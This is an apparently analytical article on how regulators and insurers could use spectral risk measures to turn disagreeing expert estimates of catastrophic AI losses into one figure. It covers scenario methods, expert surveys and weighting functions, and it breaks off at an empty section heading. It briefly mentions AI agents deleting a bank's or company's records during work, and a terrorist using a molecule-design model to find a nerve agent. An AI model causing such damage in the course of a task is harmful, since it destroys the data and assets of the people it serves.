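# Spectral risk measures for combining expert estimates of catastrophic losses from frontier AI

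## The problem of drawing one loss figure from experts who disagree

A spectral risk measure reduces an uncertain loss to a single number. It is a weighted average of all possible losses, including zero, in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. The user chooses the weights and so decides how much extra emphasis to give disasters. The idea goes back to a 2002 paper by Acerbi. According to *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), a paper on training language models, financial risk managers and actuaries now use such measures widely.

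Risk measures are hard to apply to catastrophic losses from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A bank can estimate its losses from years of trading records, but anyone estimating the losses from an AI catastrophe has to rely on the opinions of experts, who disagree widely.

### A decision with no loss history behind it

The institutions that want a loss figure include insurers who must price catastrophic exposures, governments that may end up paying for the damage, and AI companies weighing their own operational and legal risks (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025, *Dark Speculation*). Each eventually has to commit to one number, such as a premium or a reserve. For example, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify AI developers against losses that no private insurer will cover, and charge each developer a fee in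 proportion to its risk, which would be estimated by surveying experts. If the experts disagree, their estimates still have to be combined into one fee for each developer.

For the largest losses, a government will probably do the calculations. Insurers call a rare event a catastrophe once it costs some hundreds of millions of dollars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the limit of private insurance capacity in the low tens of billions and describes larger losses as almost uninsurable in private markets.

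An insurer normally prices a risk from past claims, but claims for AI are few and vary widely. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, lists a loss of 812 Canadian dollars over an airline's chatbot, a $25 million deepfake fraud and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These wrongs are so different that it is doubtful they belong in one data set. The largest is less than a sixtieth of $100 billion, so even a perfect record of past claims would not include losses of the size in question. Many insurers have responded by asking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and American state regulators have approved more than 80% of these requests.

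Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) call this lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI risks. It also affects much more ordinary risks. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) deals with the risk that many subscribers to an AI service run up unusual costs at the same time, and it can estimate this risk only by analogy, for example with cloud outages. A longer record would not settle the matter either. *Dark Speculation* borrows Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible. That habit is especially dangerous with a new technology, because no one has yet thought of some of the ways the technology could go wrong.

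So the institution asks experts, as nuclear safety analysts have long done. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies this practice to AI, asking each expert for a best guess and a range around it.

### What the experts supply, and three invented ones

The institution needs a *loss distribution* from each expert, meaning the probabilities that the expert assigns to each size of loss over a stated period, here one year. It combines *frequency*, which is how often the expert expects an event to happen, with *severity*, which is how large the loss is if it does. Frequency times average severity gives the *expected loss*, the average annual loss over a very long run of identical years. The 99% *quantile* is the loss that the year's outcome has a 99% probability of staying at or below, so a larger loss happens in at most one year in a hundred.

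Suppose a regulator asks three experts the question. The experts and their numbers are invented. Each has in mind a single event that happens at most once in the year.

| Expert | Chance of the event in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0 |
| B | 1% | $1,000 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
| C | 5% | $10,000 billion | $500 billion | $10,000 billion |

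Disagreements about frequency and severity multiply. C's probability is 50 times A's and C's loss is 100 times A's, so C's expected loss is 5,000 times as large. The quantiles change even more abruptly. B's 99% quantile is zero, because B sees a 99% chance of no loss in a given year, but B's 99.5% quantile is the full $1,000 billion.

The obvious method, averaging the three expected losses, gives about $170 billion, a figure none of the experts believes. It is 17 times B's expected loss and about a third of C's, and C's estimate accounts for 98% of it. Without C's estimate, the average would be about $5 billion.

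*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and may revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years. For dangerous AI capabilities, and assuming no new safety measures, the panel's average probability of that level was 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts still disagreed about severity after three rounds, most of all in the tails, where they "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is.

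If the risk is the same every year, 21.5% over five years comes to a little under 5% a year, which is close to expert C's estimate. But the comparison is loose, because the catastrophic level also covered harms without a price, such as the collapse of democratic institutions, so the figure is not the probability of a $100 billion loss. The financial part of the level also ran from $100 billion to beyond $10 trillion, the whole range from A's loss to C's. Two experts could both have put 20 points on "catastrophic" while picturing losses that differed by a factor of 100. A survey of this kind therefore doesn't show how probability is spread across the largest losses, which a loss distribution requires.

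Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people rather than one million. Estimates also depend on the assumed pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. When the same survey lowered the threshold to an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert answered 62% and the median member of the public 35%. A regulator who collects such numbers without fixing the event, the period and the assumed pace of progress will be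 averaging answers to different questions.

### Bad outcomes and worried experts

The two surveys also summarize their panels differently. The Delphi study reports means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. For the three invented experts, the mean expected loss is $170 billion and the median is $10 billion. These figures differ only in how they weight the experts, which is easy to confuse with how much weight a bad outcome should get relative to a mild one.

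The regulator's attitude to outcomes matters even if it trusts B completely and so believes there is a 1% chance each year of losing $1,000 billion. A *risk-neutral* regulator considers only the expected loss, so it would pay up to $10 billion a year to remove that danger. A *risk-averse* regulator might pay $30 billion without doubting B's numbers, because it minds a single enormous loss more than the same amount spread over many years. How much more it minds is a matter of preference, or perhaps of duty to the public, and doesn't depend on B's expertise in AI.

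Whether C deserves as much trust as A is a separate question about who is more likely to be right. The experts' past forecasts, their reasons, and how they came to be on the panel are all relevant evidence. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that earlier research found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Either point might be a reason to give the more pessimistic answers less weight. One could reply that specialists know things that general forecasters do not, which is why the study recruited them.

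Leaning towards C's estimate is easily confused with aversion to catastrophe because both raise the final figure. A cautious regulator may well use C's estimate "to be on the safe side". That regulator has adopted the belief that a $10,000 billion loss has a 5% chance of happening this year because the belief is frightening. If someone then finds a plain error in C's reasoning, C's influence on the figure should fall, while the regulator's aversion to catastrophe should stay the same. A regulator who has used C's estimate to express that aversion can't reduce one without reducing the other.

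Risk aversion can also raise the amount a person would pay for protection while their choice of expert lowers it. Someone extremely averse to catastrophe who finds A the most convincing might pay $1 billion a year, ten times the loss A expects. A risk-neutral person who believes C would pay $500 billion. In this example, the choice of whom to believe changes the answer far more than a tenfold markup for risk aversion does.

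The weighting function in a spectral risk measure sets how much each outcome counts, but it doesn't settle which expert's probabilities are right. *Spectral risk measures and uncertainty* (2019) likewise treats the weighting function as a reflection of the user's risk aversion, and uncertainty about the probabilities as a separate source of error, since each set of probabilities generally leads to a different value of the measure. Applying the same weighting function to the distributions from A, B and C would give three numbers. Someone would still have to decide what to do with them, or else merge the three distributions first.

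### The missing attitude to risk

The leading proposal for estimating AI catastrophe losses from scenarios, by Carpenter and colleagues, assumes risk neutrality, the simplest attitude to outcomes. One group writes detailed accounts of imagined catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters estimates the frequency and severity of each. The central estimate is the sum of frequency times mean severity across the catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues list as a limitation that they have not considered the policymaker's appetite for risk, because "the framework here has been constructed under risk neutrality".

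For example, a 10% chance of losing $100 billion, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion, and a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000 billion all have an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Under risk neutrality they are interchangeable, but most finance ministers would not see them that way. The framework does penalize poor estimates of the variance of losses, or how widely they scatter around their average, but it leaves open how much anyone should mind the variance itself.

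Risk neutrality is a fair approximation for an insurer with thousands of small, unrelated policies, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over the year. Catastrophic AI losses don't cancel out in this way. According to the CSIS study, thousands of businesses run on the same few models, so one defect could hit all of them together. A government facing a $10,000 billion loss also can't offset it against the better luck of similar governments. However, Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators against choosing the most restrictive response merely because an exercise has produced a horrifying scenario. Risk aversion gives extra weight to exactly those scenarios, whose probabilities experts know least about.

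Spectral weighting is one way to include the policymaker's attitude in the calculation. Researchers have already applied parts of the idea to AI. The closest work, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), describes two standard measures for losses in AI scenarios. Value-at-risk is a single quantile, and *expected shortfall* is the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Expected shortfall is a spectral risk measure that gives equal weight to every outcome in that share and none to the rest. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* uses the general spectral form, but to limit harmful behaviour while training a model rather than to estimate losses from a catastrophe. As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply a general weighting function to the estimates of disagreeing experts about catastrophic losses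 from frontier AI. Adding one to the framework of Carpenter and colleagues is a possible extension that they have not proposed.

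## How experts turn catastrophe scenarios into probabilities and losses

Carpenter and colleagues call their scenario-based procedure "dark speculation". An *agency*, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government office, writes stories of imagined catastrophes. Underwriters, who price insurance, work separately from the agency. The procedure produces an expected loss. A spectral risk measure also requires the shape of the loss distribution, which the agency can get only by asking more questions and making more assumptions.

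### From a written scenario to an expected loss

A scenario has to be specific enough for experts to estimate its probability and losses. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model that designs molecules to find a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the authorities shut the system down. A scenario sets out who acts, human or machine, and in what order. It should also contain a turning point, a step at which a different decision would have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, someone could have monitored the model for such requests and alerted the security services.

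Each round of the procedure has six steps:

1. The agency writes one story.
2. The underwriters estimate the event's frequency, λ, and its mean severity, ξ.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency multiplies each frequency by its mean severity and adds up the results.
5. The agency publishes the story and the estimates.
6. The agency writes a new story and starts again, for as long as another round seems worth its cost.

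Suppose the underwriters expect a collapse of cloud computing once in 50 years, with an average loss of $200 billion, and an engineered pandemic once in 500 years, with an average loss of $10,000 billion. (These numbers are invented.) The expected loss is $4 billion a year from the collapse and $20 billion from the pandemic, for a total of $24 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this total with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't write stories and thinks of each imagined catastrophe with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ for each catastrophe. If π is 25%, the analyst in the example counts $6 billion and misses $18 billion.

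The comparison treats the underwriters' numbers as correct. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero, which makes the total noisier without pushing it up or down. Nobody can test that assumption on events that haven't happened. If all the underwriters overlook the same thing, asking more underwriters won't correct the error.

The agency and the underwriters work separately so that the underwriters can be sceptical. Writers try to make a catastrophe vivid and coherent, which can make it seem more likely than it is. An underwriter with no stake in the story can accept that the event would be terrible and still give it a frequency close to zero. But the separation improves the estimate only if frightening scenarios don't lead the underwriters to overestimate frequency. Carpenter and colleagues therefore assume that the underwriters'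 error in estimating frequency shrinks as the imagined catastrophe grows. That is a strong assumption about people who have never priced an AI catastrophe, and if it is wrong, overestimates caused by fear will inflate the total.

Frequency is also harder to define than severity. The more precisely a story specifies the place, date and method, the easier its damage is to estimate, but the chance of that exact event falls towards zero. The underwriters therefore have to treat the story as one example of a class. For the subway attack, the class could be nerve-agent attacks on New York's subway, or all AI-assisted chemical attacks. A wider class has a higher frequency, and its mean severity has to be taken over all the events in it. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details of a story are enough for estimating frequency and severity. They note that the classes must not overlap if the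 agency is to add them up, or it will count some losses twice.

### The Treasury's terrorism exercise

Dark speculation is modeled on an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016 the Treasury has sent insurers an annual questionnaire, the *data call*, to find out how large those losses could be. Answering became compulsory in 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. At least 90% of the relevant companies respond, according to an August 2026 essay by Carpenter and colleagues.

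One part of the data call describes an imaginary attack. In an earlier year, it was a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium in central Atlanta. The Treasury gave the street corner, the hour and the wind direction, and asked each insurer for "your likely property damage losses", along with losses from interrupted business and injured workers. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that the cloud service returns within 168 hours.

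Each insurer estimates its total loss and how much of it the insurer itself, other insurers and the government would pay. A contractor combines the answers and passes them to the Treasury without the companies' names. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. The approach can therefore produce figures above expert A's $100 billion, though far below B's and C's.

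The Treasury asks insurers to estimate losses on the assumption that the plane has crashed, so they have no reason to consider how likely a crash is. The exercise therefore gives the severity of one scenario, and its frequency has to come from another source. Carpenter and colleagues fill this gap in dark speculation by asking the underwriters to estimate both.

Each insurer also estimates a different quantity, the losses on its own policies. If one answers $2 billion and another $50 million, they may agree about the attack and differ only because the first insures more buildings in Virginia. The Treasury adds the two figures. It would make no sense to average them or to treat the gap between them as a sign of uncertainty.

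In the August essay, Carpenter and colleagues propose that the government set up a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They point out that the terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. They also raise the objection that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, while the Treasury's scenarios are local and narrow. They reply in part that insurers already think about such damage from causes other than AI.

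That reply works better for severity than for frequency. A week without cloud computing costs about the same whether terrorists or an AI system caused it, but how often terrorists attack is weak evidence of how often AI systems will fail. Carpenter and colleagues also expect "the discipline of underwriting" to reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes. It could do so only if the AI version included a question about probability, which the terrorism version lacks.

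An AI version would probably have to cover more than insured losses, too. If each company reported only what it would owe, the total would fall as more policies excluded AI-related damage, even if the danger stayed the same. A regulator who wants to know how much experts disagree should ask every underwriter to estimate the cost of the whole catastrophe.

### How far the experts diverge

Surveys of AI experts collect competing estimates of the same event. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk. The average probability of catastrophe by September 2030 was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%), followed by cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%) and the centralization of power (18.0%). These averages fell to about 12%, 12% and 11% if governments and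 companies took "pragmatic" safety measures. The experts had to imagine those measures, so they may have had quite different policies in mind.

These probabilities can't be added up to give an overall risk of catastrophe, because a biological weapon designed with AI, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues also say they did not assess the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs.

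The study gives a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the dangerous-capabilities figure. This interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how widely the experts' answers ranged. It would narrow with more experts, however much they disagreed. About 120 experts claimed knowledge of this risk. If 100 to 120 of them answered, the interval's width implies a standard deviation between experts of about 25 percentage points. Since no one can answer below zero, a spread this wide around the 21.5% average means that some experts must have answered about 50% or more, and others close to zero.

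The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks its members new questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of the survey in May and June 2026. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

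For the much smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. Both groups saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' 62% by a quarter gives a chance of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel's average for dangerous capabilities alone was higher, at 21.5%, even though its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. The estimates differ partly because one is a mean and the other is based on a median, and partly because the Delphi study included harms that can't be priced.

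The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams and competed for prizes for writing persuasive reasons for their forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert still gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are mainly of historical interest. But comparing them with the 2026 forecasts shows that how far two groups disagree, and in which direction, can depend on the size of the event. In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction, while in 2026 they were slightly more worried than experts about an event with 50 deaths.

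Opinions also vary widely within a single profession. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers they surveyed, depending on how the question was worded, gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of leading to outcomes as bad as extinction. Wording can have a very large effect on estimates of very small probabilities. When researchers asked members of the public about the risk of extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

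| Survey | Event | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable harm without a price, from dangerous AI capabilities | September 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, wave 9 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, wave 9 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | Experts 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
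| 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (medians) |

### From answers to a loss distribution

Each row of this table gives only the chance of crossing one threshold, not a loss distribution. The estimates from dark speculation are closer because they include a cost, but a frequency and a mean severity don't determine the tail. In the three-expert example, expert B sees a 1% yearly chance of losing exactly $1,000 billion. A variant of B could have the same frequency and mean severity but expect, if the catastrophe happens, a 90% chance of losing $100 billion and a 10% chance of losing $9,100 billion.

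| | Expected yearly loss | 99.5% quantile | 99.95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, certain of the damage | $10 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
| B, unsure of the damage | $10 billion | $100 billion | $9,100 billion |

Carpenter and colleagues' total would be the same for both. A spectral risk measure could give them very different values, because it depends on the quantiles. Before anyone can compute one, the experts must agree on what they are estimating, and then each must supply a whole distribution.

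The regulator has to define what counts as an AI catastrophe. If an AI agent deletes a bank's records because an employee gave it the wrong permissions, one expert may blame the AI and another the employee. The regulator also has to specify the pace of AI progress and the safety measures that experts should assume. The assumed safety measures made a large difference to the Delphi answers.

The Delphi study's scale covers ten kinds of harm, and Saeri and colleagues concede that its thresholds may not be equivalent across them. For example, permanent authoritarian rule has the same rating as a million deaths but might be closer in severity to 100 million. A regulator can't convert a rating into dollars without knowing which harm the expert had in mind, and converting deaths would also require a dollar value per life. The scale also has a gap between "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and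 "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no rating. To avoid these problems, the regulator could ask for financial losses alone and collect estimates of deaths separately.

To turn a long-range forecast into a yearly probability, someone has to assume how the risk is spread over time. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert's 10% probability by 2100 gives about 0.14% a year when spread evenly, while the same expert's 1% by 2030 gives about 0.22% a year. If progress is slow, the 2100 forecast gives the higher yearly figure, about 0.03% compared with 0.02% from the 2030 one. It is simpler to ask experts directly about the coming year.

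**The distribution.** An expert can give the chance of the event and then answer a few questions about its severity. If the event happens, what loss has a 50% chance of being exceeded? What about a 10% chance, and a 1% chance? For an event that can happen at most once a year, with probability *p*, the chance that the year's loss exceeds some amount *x* is

P(yearly loss > *x*) = *p* × P(loss > *x*, if the event happens).

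Under this formula, an expert who thinks the event is more likely has to estimate a higher quantile of severity for the same quantile of annual loss. A loss at the 99.95% quantile has at most a 0.05% chance of being exceeded in a year. For B, whose event has a 1% chance, 0.05% is a twentieth of the cases in which the event happens, so the figure needed is the 95% quantile of severity. For C, whose event has a 5% chance, it is a hundredth of those cases, so the figure needed is the 99% quantile.

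Experts can estimate points on the distribution of a clearly defined loss. In the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2031. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast was $70 billion, and they saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. But these points are only the median and the 75th percentile, and they concern a type of crime that already costs nearly $21 billion a year. A catastrophe estimate needs points much further out, with no such record to start from. Asking each expert for a best guess and a range also misses those points if the range stops short of the extremes.

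Where good records exist, the loss distribution can come from data instead of experts. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price the damage that AI agents do at work, for example by deleting a company's database. They use fixed rules to turn each log of an agent's actions into a dollar loss, then base the premium on the expected loss and the expected shortfall in the worst 5% of cases. Experts checked the rules and accepted 295 of 300 results unchanged. This is a full calculation with a simple spectral measure. It works because each log records what an agent did to a particular customer, and no such logs exist for a $1,000 billion catastrophe.

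A regulator with many scenarios usually has to combine them by simulation. For each simulated year, a computer draws the number of events in each scenario and a loss for each event, then adds up all the losses. After perhaps a million simulated years, it sorts the totals from smallest to largest and reads off the quantiles. Carpenter and colleagues' model suits this approach because it treats catastrophes as random arrivals with random losses. The regulator would still need to specify the full distribution of severity, which the model leaves general.

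The simulation also depends on which catastrophes would happen together. Suppose that an expert lists ten, each with a 1% yearly chance and a loss of $1,000 billion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year however they are related, so their relationship doesn't affect a risk-neutral total. If the ten are independent, the chance of more than one in the same year is about 0.4%, and the 99% and 99.5% quantiles are both $1,000 billion. If a single cause would trigger all ten at once, the 99.5% quantile rises to $10,000 billion and the 99% quantile falls to zero.

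Linked losses are a realistic worry for AI because many businesses depend on the same few models. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that one disaster can set off others, and that attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new weakness. Experts who assess each scenario separately therefore need to say how the scenarios are connected.

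## How a weighting function turns a loss distribution into one number

Once an expert has supplied a whole loss distribution, a regulator can reduce it to a spectral risk measure with one formula:

ρ(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) q(u) du

X is the yearly loss, and q(u) is its quantile at probability level u, so q(0.99) is the 99% quantile. The weighting function φ(u) sets how much q(u) counts. The regulator divides the probability scale from 0 to 1 into thin slices, multiplies the loss in each slice by the slice's weight and width, and adds up the results. If every weight is 1, the total is the expected loss.

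Expert B gives a 1% chance of a $1,000 billion loss, so q(u) is zero up to u = 0.99 and $1,000 billion above that. The slices up to 0.99 add nothing, so B's figure is $1,000 billion times the share of the total weight that falls on the worst 1% of cases. With equal weights, that share is 1% and the figure is $10 billion. If the regulator puts 20% of the weight on those cases, the figure is $200 billion.

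### Conditions on the weights

Not every set of weights gives a sensible measure. The usual standard is *coherence*, which Artzner and colleagues defined in the late 1990s. Yin and Zhu (2015), in *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics*, list its four requirements:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is at least as large as another in every circumstance, its figure is at least as large.
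- Translation invariance: adding a certain $10 billion to a loss adds $10 billion to its figure.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every possible loss doubles the figure.
- Subadditivity: the figure for two losses together is never more than the sum of their separate figures.

Acerbi (2001) proved that the formula gives a coherent measure if and only if the weights are never negative, never fall as the loss grows, and sum to 1. The proof is in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, the working version of the 2002 paper.

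A negative weight would break monotonicity. If a range of moderately bad outcomes had a negative weight, making those outcomes worse would lower the risk figure, so the regulator could appear to have reduced the risk when the losses had grown.

Weights that don't total 1 would break translation invariance. If they totalled 1.2, a guaranteed loss of $10 billion would count as $12 billion. A total of 1 also means the figure can never exceed the largest possible loss, so B's figure can't be more than $1,000 billion, or 100 times its expected loss, however averse to catastrophe the regulator is.

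Weights that fall as losses grow would break subadditivity. Suppose that next year has two equally likely outcomes. In one, AI company A causes $30 billion of damage and company B causes none. In the other, B causes $20 billion and A causes none. A regulator who puts 60% of the weight on the milder half of cases and 40% on the worse half would value A's damage at $12 billion and B's at $8 billion. The combined loss is either $20 billion or $30 billion, which the same weights value at $24 billion. This is $4 billion more than the sum of the separate figures, even though the two companies never cause damage at the same time. If the regulator swaps the weights, the separate figures are $18 billion and $12 billion, and the combined figure is $26 billion, which is less than their sum.

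Acerbi's conditions allow flat weights, so the expected loss counts as a spectral measure. Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, prefer a stricter rule under which the weights must always rise. Their rule excludes both the expected loss and expected shortfall, which gives every outcome in the tail the same weight. Acerbi sees no purely financial reason to prefer one permitted weighting to another and leaves the choice to the user.

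### Why value-at-risk fails

Value-at-risk puts all the weight on the loss at one probability level and none on larger losses. This violates Acerbi's condition that the weights must not decrease as losses get larger.

Suppose two independent dangers each have B's 1% chance of a $1,000 billion loss. The 99% value-at-risk of each is zero. But the chance that neither loss happens is 98.01%, so the 99% value-at-risk of the two together is $1,000 billion. A regulator who assessed them one at a time by this measure would report no risk from either. Yin and Zhu describe the same failure with two independent 2% risks at the 97.5% level.

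Whether value-at-risk fails subadditivity depends on the level. At 99.5%, value-at-risk is $1,000 billion for each danger and also for the pair, so subadditivity holds. Yin and Zhu show more generally that value-at-risk becomes subadditive far enough into the tail when losses have an upper limit. This helps little with rare catastrophes, where a small change of level moves value-at-risk from zero to the entire loss. Expected shortfall at 99% is subadditive in this example. It is $1,000 billion for each danger and $1,010 billion for both, because in nearly all of the worst 1% of years only one of them happens.

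### The opposite sign convention

In Acerbi's papers, X is a profit, so losses are negative and the worst outcomes have the lowest probability levels. The weighting function therefore falls as u rises, and the formula starts with a minus sign. Acerbi also labels expected shortfall by the share of bad cases, so Acerbi's 5% level is the 95% level here. Dowd and colleagues point out that the two conventions are equivalent.

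But mixing them up is a serious mistake. A regulator who applied a falling weighting function from a paper about profits to losses would give catastrophes the least weight. With one common choice, exponential weights with a parameter of 10, B's figure would be about $5 million instead of $95 billion.

### Replacing the probabilities

Actuaries had already reached the same measures another way. *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density* (Wang, 1996) starts from how insurers divide a large loss into layers. One insurer might cover the first $100 billion of damage and another the next $100 billion. Let S(x) be the probability that the loss exceeds x. A very thin layer at x pays out only if the loss exceeds x, so its expected payout is its thickness times S(x). Adding up the expected payouts of all the layers gives the expected loss.

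To include risk aversion, Wang replaces each probability S(x) with a larger one, g(S(x)). For losses that can't be negative, the measure becomes

ρ(X) = ∫₀^∞ g(S(x)) dx

The distortion function g rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1 and must be *concave*, meaning its slope never increases. Concavity makes the percentage markup from s to g(s) larger for rarer losses. Wirch and Hardy (2006), in *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance*, proved that the measure is coherent if and only if g is concave.

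For B, S(x) is 1% for every x below $1,000 billion. Each $1 billion layer therefore costs $10 million on average, and the thousand layers together cost $10 billion. If g(0.01) is 10%, each layer costs $100 million and B's figure is $100 billion. The regulator still believes the catastrophe has a 1% chance, and uses the 10% only to count a rare loss more heavily.

The two formulas are linked by φ(u) = g′(1 − u), where g′ is the slope of g. So g(s) is the total weight on the worst share s of cases, and g is concave exactly when the weights never fall as losses grow. Acerbi notes the similarity to Wang's theorem, which predates the idea of coherence in finance.

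### Four families of weights

A regulator could choose any curve that meets Acerbi's conditions, but most applications use a family of curves with one adjustable parameter. In this table, N is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve), and N⁻¹ is its inverse.

| Family | Distortion function g(s) | Weighting function φ(u) | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall | s/(1 − α), up to a maximum of 1 | 1/(1 − α) above α, otherwise 0 | α from 0 to 1 |
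| Exponential | (1 − e^(−ks)) / (1 − e^(−k)) | k e^(−k(1−u)) / (1 − e^(−k)) | k above 0 |
| Power | s^a | a(1 − u)^(a−1) | a between 0 and 1 |
| Wang transform | N(N⁻¹(s) + θ) | e^(θN⁻¹(u) − θ²/2) | θ above 0 |

A larger α, k or θ puts more weight on the tail, and so does a smaller a. The curves have quite different shapes, as the weights at four probability levels show.

| | u = 0.5 | u = 0.9 | u = 0.99 | u = 0.999 |
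|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Exponential, k = 10 | 0.07 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Power, a = 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Wang transform, θ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

The weighting function for expected shortfall is a single step. Expected shortfall must be defined carefully when a distribution has jumps, as B's does, because formulas that agree for smooth distributions then give different results. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that some of these formulas are then no longer coherent. For B at the 95% level, the average of all losses above the 95% quantile is $1,000 billion, because that quantile is zero and only the catastrophe exceeds it. The average of all losses at or above the quantile is $10 billion, because it includes every year. The coherent version averages exactly the worst 5% of cases.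 One fifth of these are catastrophes and the rest cost nothing, so the average is $200 billion.

Exponential weights rise smoothly to a maximum at u = 1. When k is 10, the maximum weight is about 10. Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures*, derive these weights from a standard model of risk aversion and find them well behaved for losses that follow a bell curve.

Power weights have no maximum. With a = 0.5, the weight roughly triples each time outcomes become ten times rarer. The family goes back to Wang's *Insurance Pricing and Increased Limits Ratemaking by Proportional Hazards Transforms* (1995), which raised tail probabilities to a power below one. In the 1996 paper, Wang compared power weighting with six other families on two risks, each with an expected loss of 1. The first was a 25% chance of losing 4, and the second had a long tail and infinite variance. Wang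 set each family's parameter so that the first risk had a value of 1.3. Only power weighting then gave the second risk a higher value than the first. Wang counted this in its favour because most insurers would consider the second risk more dangerous.

The Wang transform came later, so that test doesn't cover it. It turns each probability into a position on the bell curve, moves the position by θ and turns it back into a probability. A 1% chance is 2.33 standard deviations from the middle. If θ is 0.5, it moves to 1.83, which corresponds to a 3.4% chance. Wang (2002), in *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, points out that if losses follow a bell curve, the transform matches the old actuarial rule of adding a fixed number of standard deviations to the expected loss. The weights grow far more slowly than power weights, but neither family has a maximum weight, so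 both can give an infinite result for some long-tailed losses.

### Expert B's figure under each family

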